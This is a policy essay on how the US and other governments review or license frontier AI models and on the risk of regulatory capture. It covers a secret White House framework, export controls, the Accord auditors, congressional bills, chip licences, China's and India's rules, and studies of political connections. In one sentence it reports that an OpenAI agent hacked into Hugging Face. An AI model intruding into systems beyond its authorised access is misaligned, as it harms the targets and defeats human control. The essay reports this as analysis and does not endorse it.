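On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. The next day officials showed the final text to a group of invited companies but did not let them scan or photograph it, so even those companies now rely partly on memory. What outsiders know comes mainly from people at those meetings, who described the contents to Axios:

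- The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It defines neither term clearly.
- It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download.
- Officials from several agencies review a model, with no single office in charge.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment and detailed logs record who uses it.
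- Companies have no process for reporting incidents to the public.

In Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), one source summed up the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". This source and the others were anonymous, and they may have remembered details differently or had reasons to complain.

It was also unclear who would be a "trusted partner". The choice matters because early access is valuable. A bank that gets a model like Mythos a month early can find and repair flaws in its systems before attackers have the same tool. A security company can sell a service its competitors cannot match. The order lets the developer and the government choose the partners together, but it sets no criteria and gives rejected companies no way to object.

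Twenty-eight organisations, from Public Citizen on the left to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that the government might withhold some portions for security reasons, but warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and disadvantage smaller and open-source developers.

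The warning about small closed-model developers is more convincing than the one about open developers. A start-up that does not know the threshold cannot tell whether its next model will be delayed by a month, while Anthropic, Google and OpenAI helped edit the text. Open developers do not face the review, so any disadvantage to them would have to come from missing out on early access or the government's trust.

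### The lawsuit over the text

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes what it sees as abuses of executive power, filed a Freedom of Information Act request on 7 August for the text of the framework, its legal authority and the names of the trusted partners. It sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains the group's concern that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products and which customers may use them, and that neither Congress nor the public can check those choices.

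On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index of withheld documents, which include a seven-page file dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The file's text was still secret when Bot Mutiny reported this on 6 November.

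The government's reasons for withholding the file are hard to reconcile with its earlier statements. It cited three exemptions in the Act, one of which covers classified information. But in August an official implied that the text was unclassified, saying that the lack of classification alone was no reason to "broadcast" it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Another exemption, for internal deliberations, is harder to claim for a finished text that officials had already shown to companies.

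If the tests themselves were public, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign agencies would learn which abilities worry the United States most. Publishing who decides, how long they have and how partners are chosen would cause neither problem. An article in Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the hacking tests classified but publishing a rough screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

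### A licence in all but name?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest case against these arrangements. The centre, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the June controls made every later request hard to refuse, and that a president who controls releases in secret could reward friends. He could name one party's committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other's, or hold back a model while approving a competitor in which his family had invested. The centre offers no evidence that either has happened, but it does point to the administration's record with Anthropic. The Defense Department has been trying to designate the company a "supply chain risk" since February, after a dispute over a military contract.

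Some critics on the right agree about the licensing. When Trump signed the order, an essayist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours new technology, predicted that it would create an involuntary preapproval system. By 26 June he considered himself proved right, as he wrote in the foundation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). David Sacks, who has accused Anthropic of wanting a regulator that would block competitors, warned that restricting access to the best American models would undercut Trump's own strategy for winning the AI race.

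The government can answer that the danger was real and that Congress had given it no better tool. That answer became stronger later in the summer, when an OpenAI agent hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects to the lack of published rules and of courts able to review the decisions, because without them the public could not tell a security decision from a favour or a punishment.

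Two models are a small sample. In both cases the government relented within three weeks, and officials gave a reason that matched what the models could do. One person who discussed the framework with Axios said that companies cooperate because they want to be in the government's "good graces". That suggests a company would expect to face some consequence for refusing, but no company is known to have tested this by refusing.

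### The Accord and its auditors

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The Accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December. By the end of December each company is to have its own safety monitoring team, an outside auditor, and a public schedule for building technical safety controls. By the end of January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will try to have a committee of independent directors check its compliance.

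Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company is to choose its own auditor and presumably pay for it. Gujarat's factories also chose and paid their auditors before the experiment there. The companies have to hire auditors a month before they must have the standards that an auditor would check. Each company also writes its own standards, so even an honest auditor may certify weak ones.

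Industry can pay for oversight without each company choosing its own overseer. American stockbrokers pay compulsory fees to a body called FINRA, which inspects them and can expel them, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposed a looser system for AI. Governments would license private regulators, require AI companies to buy regulation from one of them, and withdraw the licence of any regulator that failed to meet public goals. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. The proposal would use the companies' money and expertise, which governments lack, but companies could shop for a lenient regulator unless officials were able to recognise lenience.

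### Three bills

A law could replace these informal arrangements. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws.

| | Sponsor | Main differences |
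|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for harm their models do to others without being told to, and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

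The MONITOR Act is the only one of the three that would require a licence, with officials having to approve every covered model. Under the other two, a company could go ahead unless officials stopped it. This affects who is harmed when a regulator is slow or understaffed. If a 30-day review took 90 days, the developer would lose two months of sales under the MONITOR Act, while under the FRONTIER Act the public would spend those two months using a model that officials had not finished checking. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

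All three bills would give the decision to the department whose secretary signed the June letter. But a regulator created by an ordinary statute is normally subject to the Administrative Procedure Act, so a company could ask a court to overturn a refusal that was arbitrary or unsupported by evidence. Export control decisions are exempt from this kind of review. Unless the bills contain a similar exemption, they would therefore give a blocked developer a better appeal than Anthropic had. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to go further by requiring disclosure of any restriction and perhaps giving itself the power to override it.

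### Chip export licences

The chips that train AI models have needed real licences for longer. Since October 2022, companies have needed the Commerce Department's permission to sell the most advanced ones to China. Applications are confidential by law, so outsiders learn about individual decisions mainly from the companies or the press.

Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay below the limits. In April 2025 the government required a licence for it anyway. In July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, the government said it would grant the licences. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from the licensed sales, down from the 20 percent Trump said he had first asked for.

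Critics said the payment was illegal, because federal law forbids charging a fee for an export licence application and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Trump replied that the H20 was outdated and that the United States should get something in return. Nvidia said it followed the rules the government set. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the much more powerful H200 in exchange for a 25 percent cut of the sales. The next month the administration turned the payment into a tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way to China, which gave it a firmer legal basis.

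A payment to the treasury is much better than one to an official's family, because the public gets part of the rent. But it still gives the government a financial reason to approve sales that its own security rules were meant to prevent. The government negotiated the terms privately with one or two companies, so nobody can say whether a different seller would have got the same deal.

The most serious allegation concerns the United Arab Emirates. In May 2025 the Trump administration agreed in outline to let the country import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. In September the New York Times reported that MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm, had agreed two weeks before the chip agreement to use a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto company, for a $2 billion investment. In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that a company backed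 by MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, had bought 49 percent of World Liberty for $500 million days before Trump took office.

The White House denied any conflict of interest, and Trump said his sons handled the business. The payments and the licences are on record, but the Times wrote that it had no evidence that either side had explicitly offered one deal in return for the other. The administration also had a policy reason for the chip agreement, which was to keep the Emirates from turning to Chinese suppliers.

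Chinese companies have also rented American chips in data centres abroad, which did not require a licence. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The rule is aimed at remote use, as the June letter to Anthropic was, but unlike the letter it is public and applies to every company.

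### China's registration system

China has required permission for public AI services since August 2023. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services require any service able to influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Although registration is formally a filing, in practice a company cannot launch a chatbot to the public until the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, accepts it.

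A technical standard of February 2024 describes how companies should test their own models. They must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, the first of which is content that violates "core socialist values". At least 900 of 1,000 sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a list of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of a list of questions it should answer. The second list prevents a model from passing by refusing everything.

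China's regulator publishes the names of registered services, and 302 had been registered by the end of 2024. That number is evidence against China using registration to reserve its domestic market for a few favoured firms. But a Chinese official told the Financial Times in November 2024 that foreign companies would face a "difficult and long process" unless they worked with a local partner.

Companies and Chinese scholars had some influence over the rules. The April 2023 draft would have required providers to guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final version instead required them to take effective steps to improve its quality, and exempted research and services not offered to the public. Industry pressure may explain the changes, or the government may have been correcting a demand that no developer could meet. A small developer can learn more about what it must do from China's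 published standard than from the American framework, but the Chinese standard mostly tests whether a model is politically safe for the government.

### India's fifteen days

In February 2024 Google's Gemini angered Indian ministers with its answer to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. On 1 March the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering Indians any AI model that was unreliable or still under test. The advisory did not set out how to apply, what officials would look for or when they would answer. Since every language model is somewhat unreliable, the requirement could have covered all of them.

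Start-up founders and investors in India and the United States objected at once. On 4 March the minister of state, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said the permission requirement was meant for large platforms and would not apply to start-ups. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the requirement and asked companies to label unreliable models instead.

The ministry reversed itself quickly because the advisory was public, its legal force was doubtful and the people it threatened could complain openly. It also had not yet granted permission to anyone, so no company had an advantage to defend. India's industrial licensing system lasted four decades, and by the end some of the largest firms relied on it.

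### Laws without enforcers

Many developing countries write AI laws before they have anyone to enforce them. Peru passed one in July 2023, among the first in Latin America, but did not issue the detailed regulations needed to apply it until September 2025, and gave some sectors years more to comply. Privacy laws had similar delays. South Africa adopted its data protection act in 2013 but did not begin enforcing it until 2021.

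Testing a frontier model requires a lot of computing power, engineers whom AI companies also want to hire, and access to the model, which a developer in California has little reason to give a small market. India, with far more resources than most developing countries, had left well over half of the posts at its drug regulator empty. A country that can't run its own tests can use another government's results, as smaller drug regulators often rely on American or European approvals. But this works only if the other government publishes its results, and the American framework has no known provision for this.

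## How far the older evidence applies to AI

Most of the evidence on cronyism comes from countries with lower incomes and weaker courts than the United States, where officials now review some of the most capable AI models. Three studies have looked for similar favouritism in the United States, and their results differ sharply.

### Ties to Cheney and to Geithner

Raymond Fisman, who had estimated the value of firms' ties to Suharto, later worked with four other researchers to do the same for Dick Cheney, the US vice-president from 2001 to 2009. *Estimating the value of connections to Vice-President Cheney* (Fisman, Fisman and colleagues, 2012) used links between company boards to identify firms with ties to him. The researchers examined how those firms' shares reacted to Cheney's heart attacks and to the news that he would be George W. Bush's running mate after leading the search for one.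 They also checked whether the shares rose as a Bush victory in 2000, and later a war in Iraq, became more likely. In every case they estimated the value of a tie at zero, with enough precision to rule out a large effect. They concluded that American institutions effectively prevent firms from profiting from ties to senior officials.

Timothy Geithner's nomination as US Treasury Secretary gave a very different result. He headed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York when news leaked on 21 November 2008, during the financial crisis, that President-elect Barack Obama had chosen him. *The Value of Connections in Turbulent Times* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2013) compared financial firms that had ties to Geithner with similar firms that did not. It measured ties by meetings in his official diary, shared board and non-profit memberships, and headquarters in New York City. Connected firms'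 shares did about 6 percent better by the end of the first full trading day and about 12 percent better after ten trading days. Fisman's estimate for the firms closest to Suharto was about 23 percentage points.

The government rescued Citigroup that same weekend, so the researchers left out the firms whose shares moved most closely with Citigroup's. Only 12 of the remaining firms had met Geithner. To test whether the gap was chance, they drew 5,000 random groups of unconnected firms and counted how often a group did as well as the connected firms. Other evidence points to a real effect. The cost of insuring connected firms' debt against default fell after the nomination. After a Senate committee disclosed in January 2009 that Geithner had failed to pay some taxes, connected firms' shares did worse than others until his confirmation looked safe, although this result is less precise.

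Acemoglu and colleagues don't think investors expected corruption. Geithner had a reputation for honesty and had never run for office, so he had no campaign donors to repay. They argue that an official who must act within days, under few rules, will consult and hire people he already knows. Congress had just given the Treasury $700 billion to rescue the financial system, and the public had little information about how it chose among the banks that applied. One bank, National City, sold itself to a rival after learning that the Treasury might reject its application.

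Firms with ties to Geithner had not gained when the government rescued the investment bank Bear Stearns in March 2008. Goldman Sachs also did not gain when Bush nominated its chief executive, Henry Paulson, as Treasury Secretary in 2006, while the economy was growing. Its shares fell 2.0 percent that day and the market fell 1.6 percent, though one company's shares on one day are weak evidence. In the published version of the study, *The value of connections in turbulent times*, Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2016) conclude that personal ties to top officials can matter greatly even in a country with strong institutions, at least in an acute crisis when officials have more discretion.

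A vice-president also has less to hand out than a Treasury Secretary with a rescue fund, which may explain part of the difference between the two results. Both studies measure what investors expected, and neither shows that a firm received a favour.

### Tariff exemptions and campaign donations

From July 2018 the first Trump administration imposed tariffs on Chinese imports, and American firms could apply to the Office of the US Trade Representative for exemptions. Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, studied 7,015 applications, of which the office approved 1,022, or 14.6 percent. They compared the decisions with the applicants' donations in the 2016 election, before the tariffs began.

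A one standard deviation increase in a firm's donations to Republicans raised its chance of approval by 3.9 percentage points, while the same increase in donations to Democrats lowered it by 3.4 points. The pattern held when the researchers controlled for state, industry and the number of people each firm employed. Spending on lobbyists also seemed to help, but that result was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for state. Applications that met the office's published criteria also did better, so politics was not the only factor.

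Fotak and colleagues estimate that the office would have approved about 928 applications if political spending had played no part. The difference of 94 from the actual number understates the distortion because it subtracts the exemptions some firms lost from those others gained. Investors valued an approval at about $51 million for the median firm. They also seem to have known how the process worked, since shares rose more when the office approved a firm that leaned towards the Democrats than one that leaned towards the Republicans.

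The same administration ran a separate exemption process for its steel and aluminium tariffs. The Commerce Department posted the applications and invited public comment, and an Inspector General oversaw its work. Among 14,671 requests from listed firms, donations and lobbying made no difference to the outcome, which the researchers attribute to greater openness and oversight. The comparison is imperfect because Commerce approved almost 89 percent of these requests, so approvals were less scarce. In 2019 its Inspector General also warned that unrecorded contacts between officials and interested parties gave an appearance of improper influence. The office that handled the Chinese tariffs kept poorer records. The advocacy group Public Citizen quotes a review that found inconsistent case files and no full written account of how staff reached decisions.

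These findings cover one administration. In a brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the researchers say they are still obtaining data on the relatively few exemptions that President Biden's officials handled.

All three studies concern the same rich country, so national income cannot explain why connections were worth nothing in one case and a great deal in the others. Officials' discretion, the urgency of the decision and the lack of outside checks are more likely explanations, although three studies are too few to separate their effects. The export controls that the US government imposed on Anthropic's models in June 2026 resembled the 2008 rescue more than ordinary government in all three respects. Acemoglu and colleagues expect the value of connections to fade once a crisis ends, but that may take a long time with AI because each more capable model can create a new emergency.

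### AI beside the older cases

The money at stake makes capture more likely. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August 2026. If holding back a new model cost the company a tenth of its revenue for one month, it would lose about $540 million. For comparison, three phone companies paid Gulnara Karimova about $865 million over eight years. If the company offered a bribe as large as its loss, and 60 percent of the value reached the official, as in the earlier factory example, the government's reward for honesty would have to exceed $320 million. No government will pay that, so it has to make discovery likely, share the decision among several people, or reduce what a company can gain from a bribe. A panel that decides by majority is safer than a chain of approvals, because no single member can sell a veto. A review that every sound model passes within 30 days creates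 much less rent than one with no deadline.

On balance, the small number of frontier AI developers probably makes capture more likely. A few companies can organise more easily than the public can, as Stigler argued, and rivals who compete for customers can still agree on what they want from the government. But a few companies are also easier for a regulator to watch, and as rivals they have the skill to spot each other's lapses. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, suggest that approval systems such as the one for medicines may work only in industries with few firms.

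A more important difference is that AI companies hold most of the expertise. Outsiders can buy a car and crash-test it, or read the patent on a medicine. Hadfield (2026) points out in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that academics cannot afford to build a frontier model and that trade secrecy hides how companies build theirs. An auditor who can only send questions to a chatbot doesn't know how often real users ask them or which filters shape the answers, and the company may change the model after the test. India's drug regulator relied on experts chosen by the drug companies, partly because it could not judge the evidence itself. Governments have recruited capable AI staff, but they still need the companies' cooperation to see inside a model, which makes capture more likely.

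Harm from AI is also harder to observe. Chinese officials became stricter with connected companies when their promotion depended on a count of deaths, but regulators cannot count AI disasters that have not happened. Carpenter and Ezell note that drug trials look for known harms, such as liver damage, in enough patients to estimate how common they are. With frontier AI, experts often cannot estimate the probability of a harm, and there may be harms that nobody has imagined. If officials approve a model that has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the catastrophe will almost certainly not happen, and nobody will find out that they were too lenient. This makes capture more likely and harder to prove for the gravest risks. Fraud and hacking are easier to count if companies have to report them.

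Secret rules make capture more likely, but governments can choose whether to publish them. China publishes its testing standard for chatbots, while the White House has withheld its framework for reviewing new models.

Courts and the press make capture less likely in the United States than in most of the countries where researchers have documented it. Within days, reporters learned much of what is in the White House framework, and a nonprofit could sue for the text. But American courts protect AI companies less than one might expect, because export control decisions are so hard to challenge.

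The effect of foreign competition is not yet clear. Foreign buyers helped South Korea's government see which of its firms were failing, and Chinese open models limit what a protected American company could charge. But competition with China is also AI companies' favourite argument against regulation, and a government could ban foreign models on security grounds. Carpenter and Ezell warn that strict rules in one country might drive AI laboratories to countries with looser ones. In medicine, however, Europe had looser approval rules than the United States for a long time and then tightened them.

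It is also too early to say whether companies or the state will usually take the initiative. Companies fund election committees and edit draft rules, while officials have blocked models and negotiated a share of chip sales. The answer matters because capture by companies and extortion by officials need different remedies.

### Who picks the auditor

The six companies that signed the White House Accord are to hire outside auditors, apparently of their own choosing. The best evidence against this arrangement comes from the Gujarat experiment, in which a package of reforms cut false reports by about 80 percent. A government could charge AI developers a levy to pay for audits, keep a list of qualified auditors, and randomly assign one to each company.

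Random assignment would work less well if auditors sold other services to the companies they audit. Suppose an audit pays $5 million, and the auditor also hopes for $20 million of consulting work from the developer. The developer couldn't take away the audit, but it could still withhold the consulting work, so the rules would have to ban that too. Each auditor could serve a single term of several years, long enough to learn a company's systems.

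Re-checking auditors' work is the hardest part of the Gujarat reform to copy for AI. In Gujarat, engineering colleges could measure the same chimney again, but no instrument measures the danger of a model. A regulator could instead plant a flaw in a model, give the model to auditors, and drop those who miss the flaw. This would test competence and effort, but not whether an auditor reports what it finds at a real client. Assigning auditors from a pool is still clearly better than letting developers choose them, but it would probably achieve less than it did in Gujarat.

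### Published standards and official judgement

A published standard limits favours in individual cases, but it doesn't help if the favoured firms wrote it. Indian officials were following the rules when they counted unbuilt factories as capacity, and those rules kept newcomers out. A standard also achieves little when nobody else sees how officials apply it, as with Delhi's driving test.

Officials can publish the grounds for a refusal, and later the reasons for each decision, while keeping the test questions secret so that developers cannot train models to pass them. The steel exemptions suggest that public applications and a watchdog can restrain officials while leaving them room to use their own judgement.

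Discretion is more useful for deciding what to inspect, as it was for Gujarat's inspectors. AI evaluators should be free to investigate whatever they find suspicious, but the people who can block a release should have to follow fixed rules.

Hadfield proposes a lighter requirement, which she first suggested in 2023 with two colleagues. Developers would register their most advanced models with the government and disclose, in confidence, the computing power and data used in training, the tests they had run, and the risks they knew of. They would not have to meet any standard. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a new employee may work in the country.

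Registration of this kind creates little rent, because any company that discloses the facts can register. It would also narrow the knowledge gap between officials and companies. But Hadfield wants the government to be able to suspend a registration if it discovers a serious danger, which would stop sales immediately. Without published grounds and a right of appeal, that power would expose companies to the same pressure as a licence does.

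### Competing private regulators

Hadfield also develops a proposal she had made with Jack Clark for regulatory markets, in which AI companies would choose among licensed private regulators. The government would set the required outcomes, for example that a model must not make it easier than existing tools do for a terrorist group to build a biological weapon. Each regulator would turn those outcomes into its own tests and procedures.

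Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes making the system voluntary. Developers who joined would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing their models. Ball argues that a single government regulator would give many lobbies besides the AI companies one place to apply pressure. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and media firms stand to lose business to AI, and could press the regulator to make it less useful, for instance by requiring a licensed professional to check its work. Ball also doubts that Congress would fund a regulator properly, and cites the underfunded bureau that enforces the chip export controls.

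Competition between regulators is a good defence against extortion, as Shleifer and Vishny's model suggests. But it also lets developers pick a lenient regulator, as Gujarat's factories could pick their auditors. Under Ball's plan, a developer with a lenient regulator would also be protected from some lawsuits that might otherwise have made it careful.

Ball's plan includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, and Hadfield relies on the government to supervise the private regulators. Both approaches need a government that can recognise bad results. Accident rates would soon expose a lax regulator of driverless cars, but years without a biological weapons attack could be due to luck rather than good regulation. Private regulators therefore suit harms that are frequent and easy to count. For rare catastrophes, the government would have to assign the regulators itself or do the testing.

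### Approval as for medicines

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a regulator's power to refuse approval. The two parts reinforce each other. A drug company tests more thoroughly because it needs the regulator's permission, and it behaves well because it will need permission for its next drug too.

They doubt that conditions for frontier AI are yet right for such a system, for several reasons:

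- A medicine is a fixed molecule, while developers update their models often, and customers can modify them in ways that change the risk.
- Regulators know when a drug trial takes place. An AI company can test a model privately and keep no record of the result.
- A failed drug sits harmlessly on a shelf, but a thief could copy an unreleased model, so the danger may begin before anyone applies for approval.
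- Small or foreign laboratories might develop models without telling anyone. Very large training runs are easier to detect because they need so much computing power.

Even drug regulators struggle to enforce their requirements. Companies promised 85 further studies of drugs that the US regulator approved in 2008, but had completed only 26 five years later. Bank supervision, another possible model for regulating AI, depends on more than 60,000 government examiners.

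The difficulty of defining the product matters for capture as well as safety, as China's loose definition of a new medicine showed. If officials decided case by case whether an updated model counted as new, they could spare one company a month's delay and impose it on another. A company that must apply again next year has reason to be honest about its tests, but also to agree to whatever officials ask.

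Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out requiring approval for AI. The American system for medicines took most of a century to develop. A 1906 law let officials act only against drugs already on sale, review before sale came in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. AI regulators could also start with lighter rules and learn from them, though Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning gradually is a poor plan if the first serious accident is a catastrophe.

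### If licensing breeds cronies

The older evidence suggests a simple argument against licensing AI. Scarce permissions attract favoured firms, so governments should not create them. The tariff study strengthens this argument, because it found that officials also used exemptions to punish opponents. A president who can block a model could likewise punish a developer that backed the other party.

The strongest reply is that firms also seek to avoid rules. Stigler's theory can explain missing safety rules as easily as unnecessary barriers to entry, because a safety rule may cost a few companies billions of dollars while slightly reducing a risk that everyone shares. Inspectors can also favour companies by staying away, as they seem to have done for politically connected companies in China. Deciding not to regulate would stop governments from favouring companies through barriers to entry, but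 not from favouring them by leaving safety risks unchecked.

A government can also license without a licensing law, as the export controls on Anthropic showed. Without rules written in advance, officials will improvise in an emergency, and the evidence from 2008 suggests they will turn to people they already know. A statute with published grounds, a deadline and a right of appeal would have left officials less room to do so.

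Opponents can answer that a statute is harder to get rid of than an improvised order, as India's long experience with industrial licences suggests. This is a good reason to give any licensing law an expiry date, so that its supporters have to win the argument again to keep it.

Capture is only one part of Moss and Carpenter's inequality. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year of an AI disaster that would cost $500 billion, and licensing would prevent a fifth of that expected loss. The benefit is $1 billion a year. If licensing costs $300 million a year to run and comply with, it is worth having unless capture wastes more than $700 million a year. If the chance of disaster is 0.1 percent, the benefit falls to $100 million, and licensing costs more than it saves even if every official is honest. People who agree about cronyism may therefore disagree about licensing AI because they disagree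 about the size of the danger.
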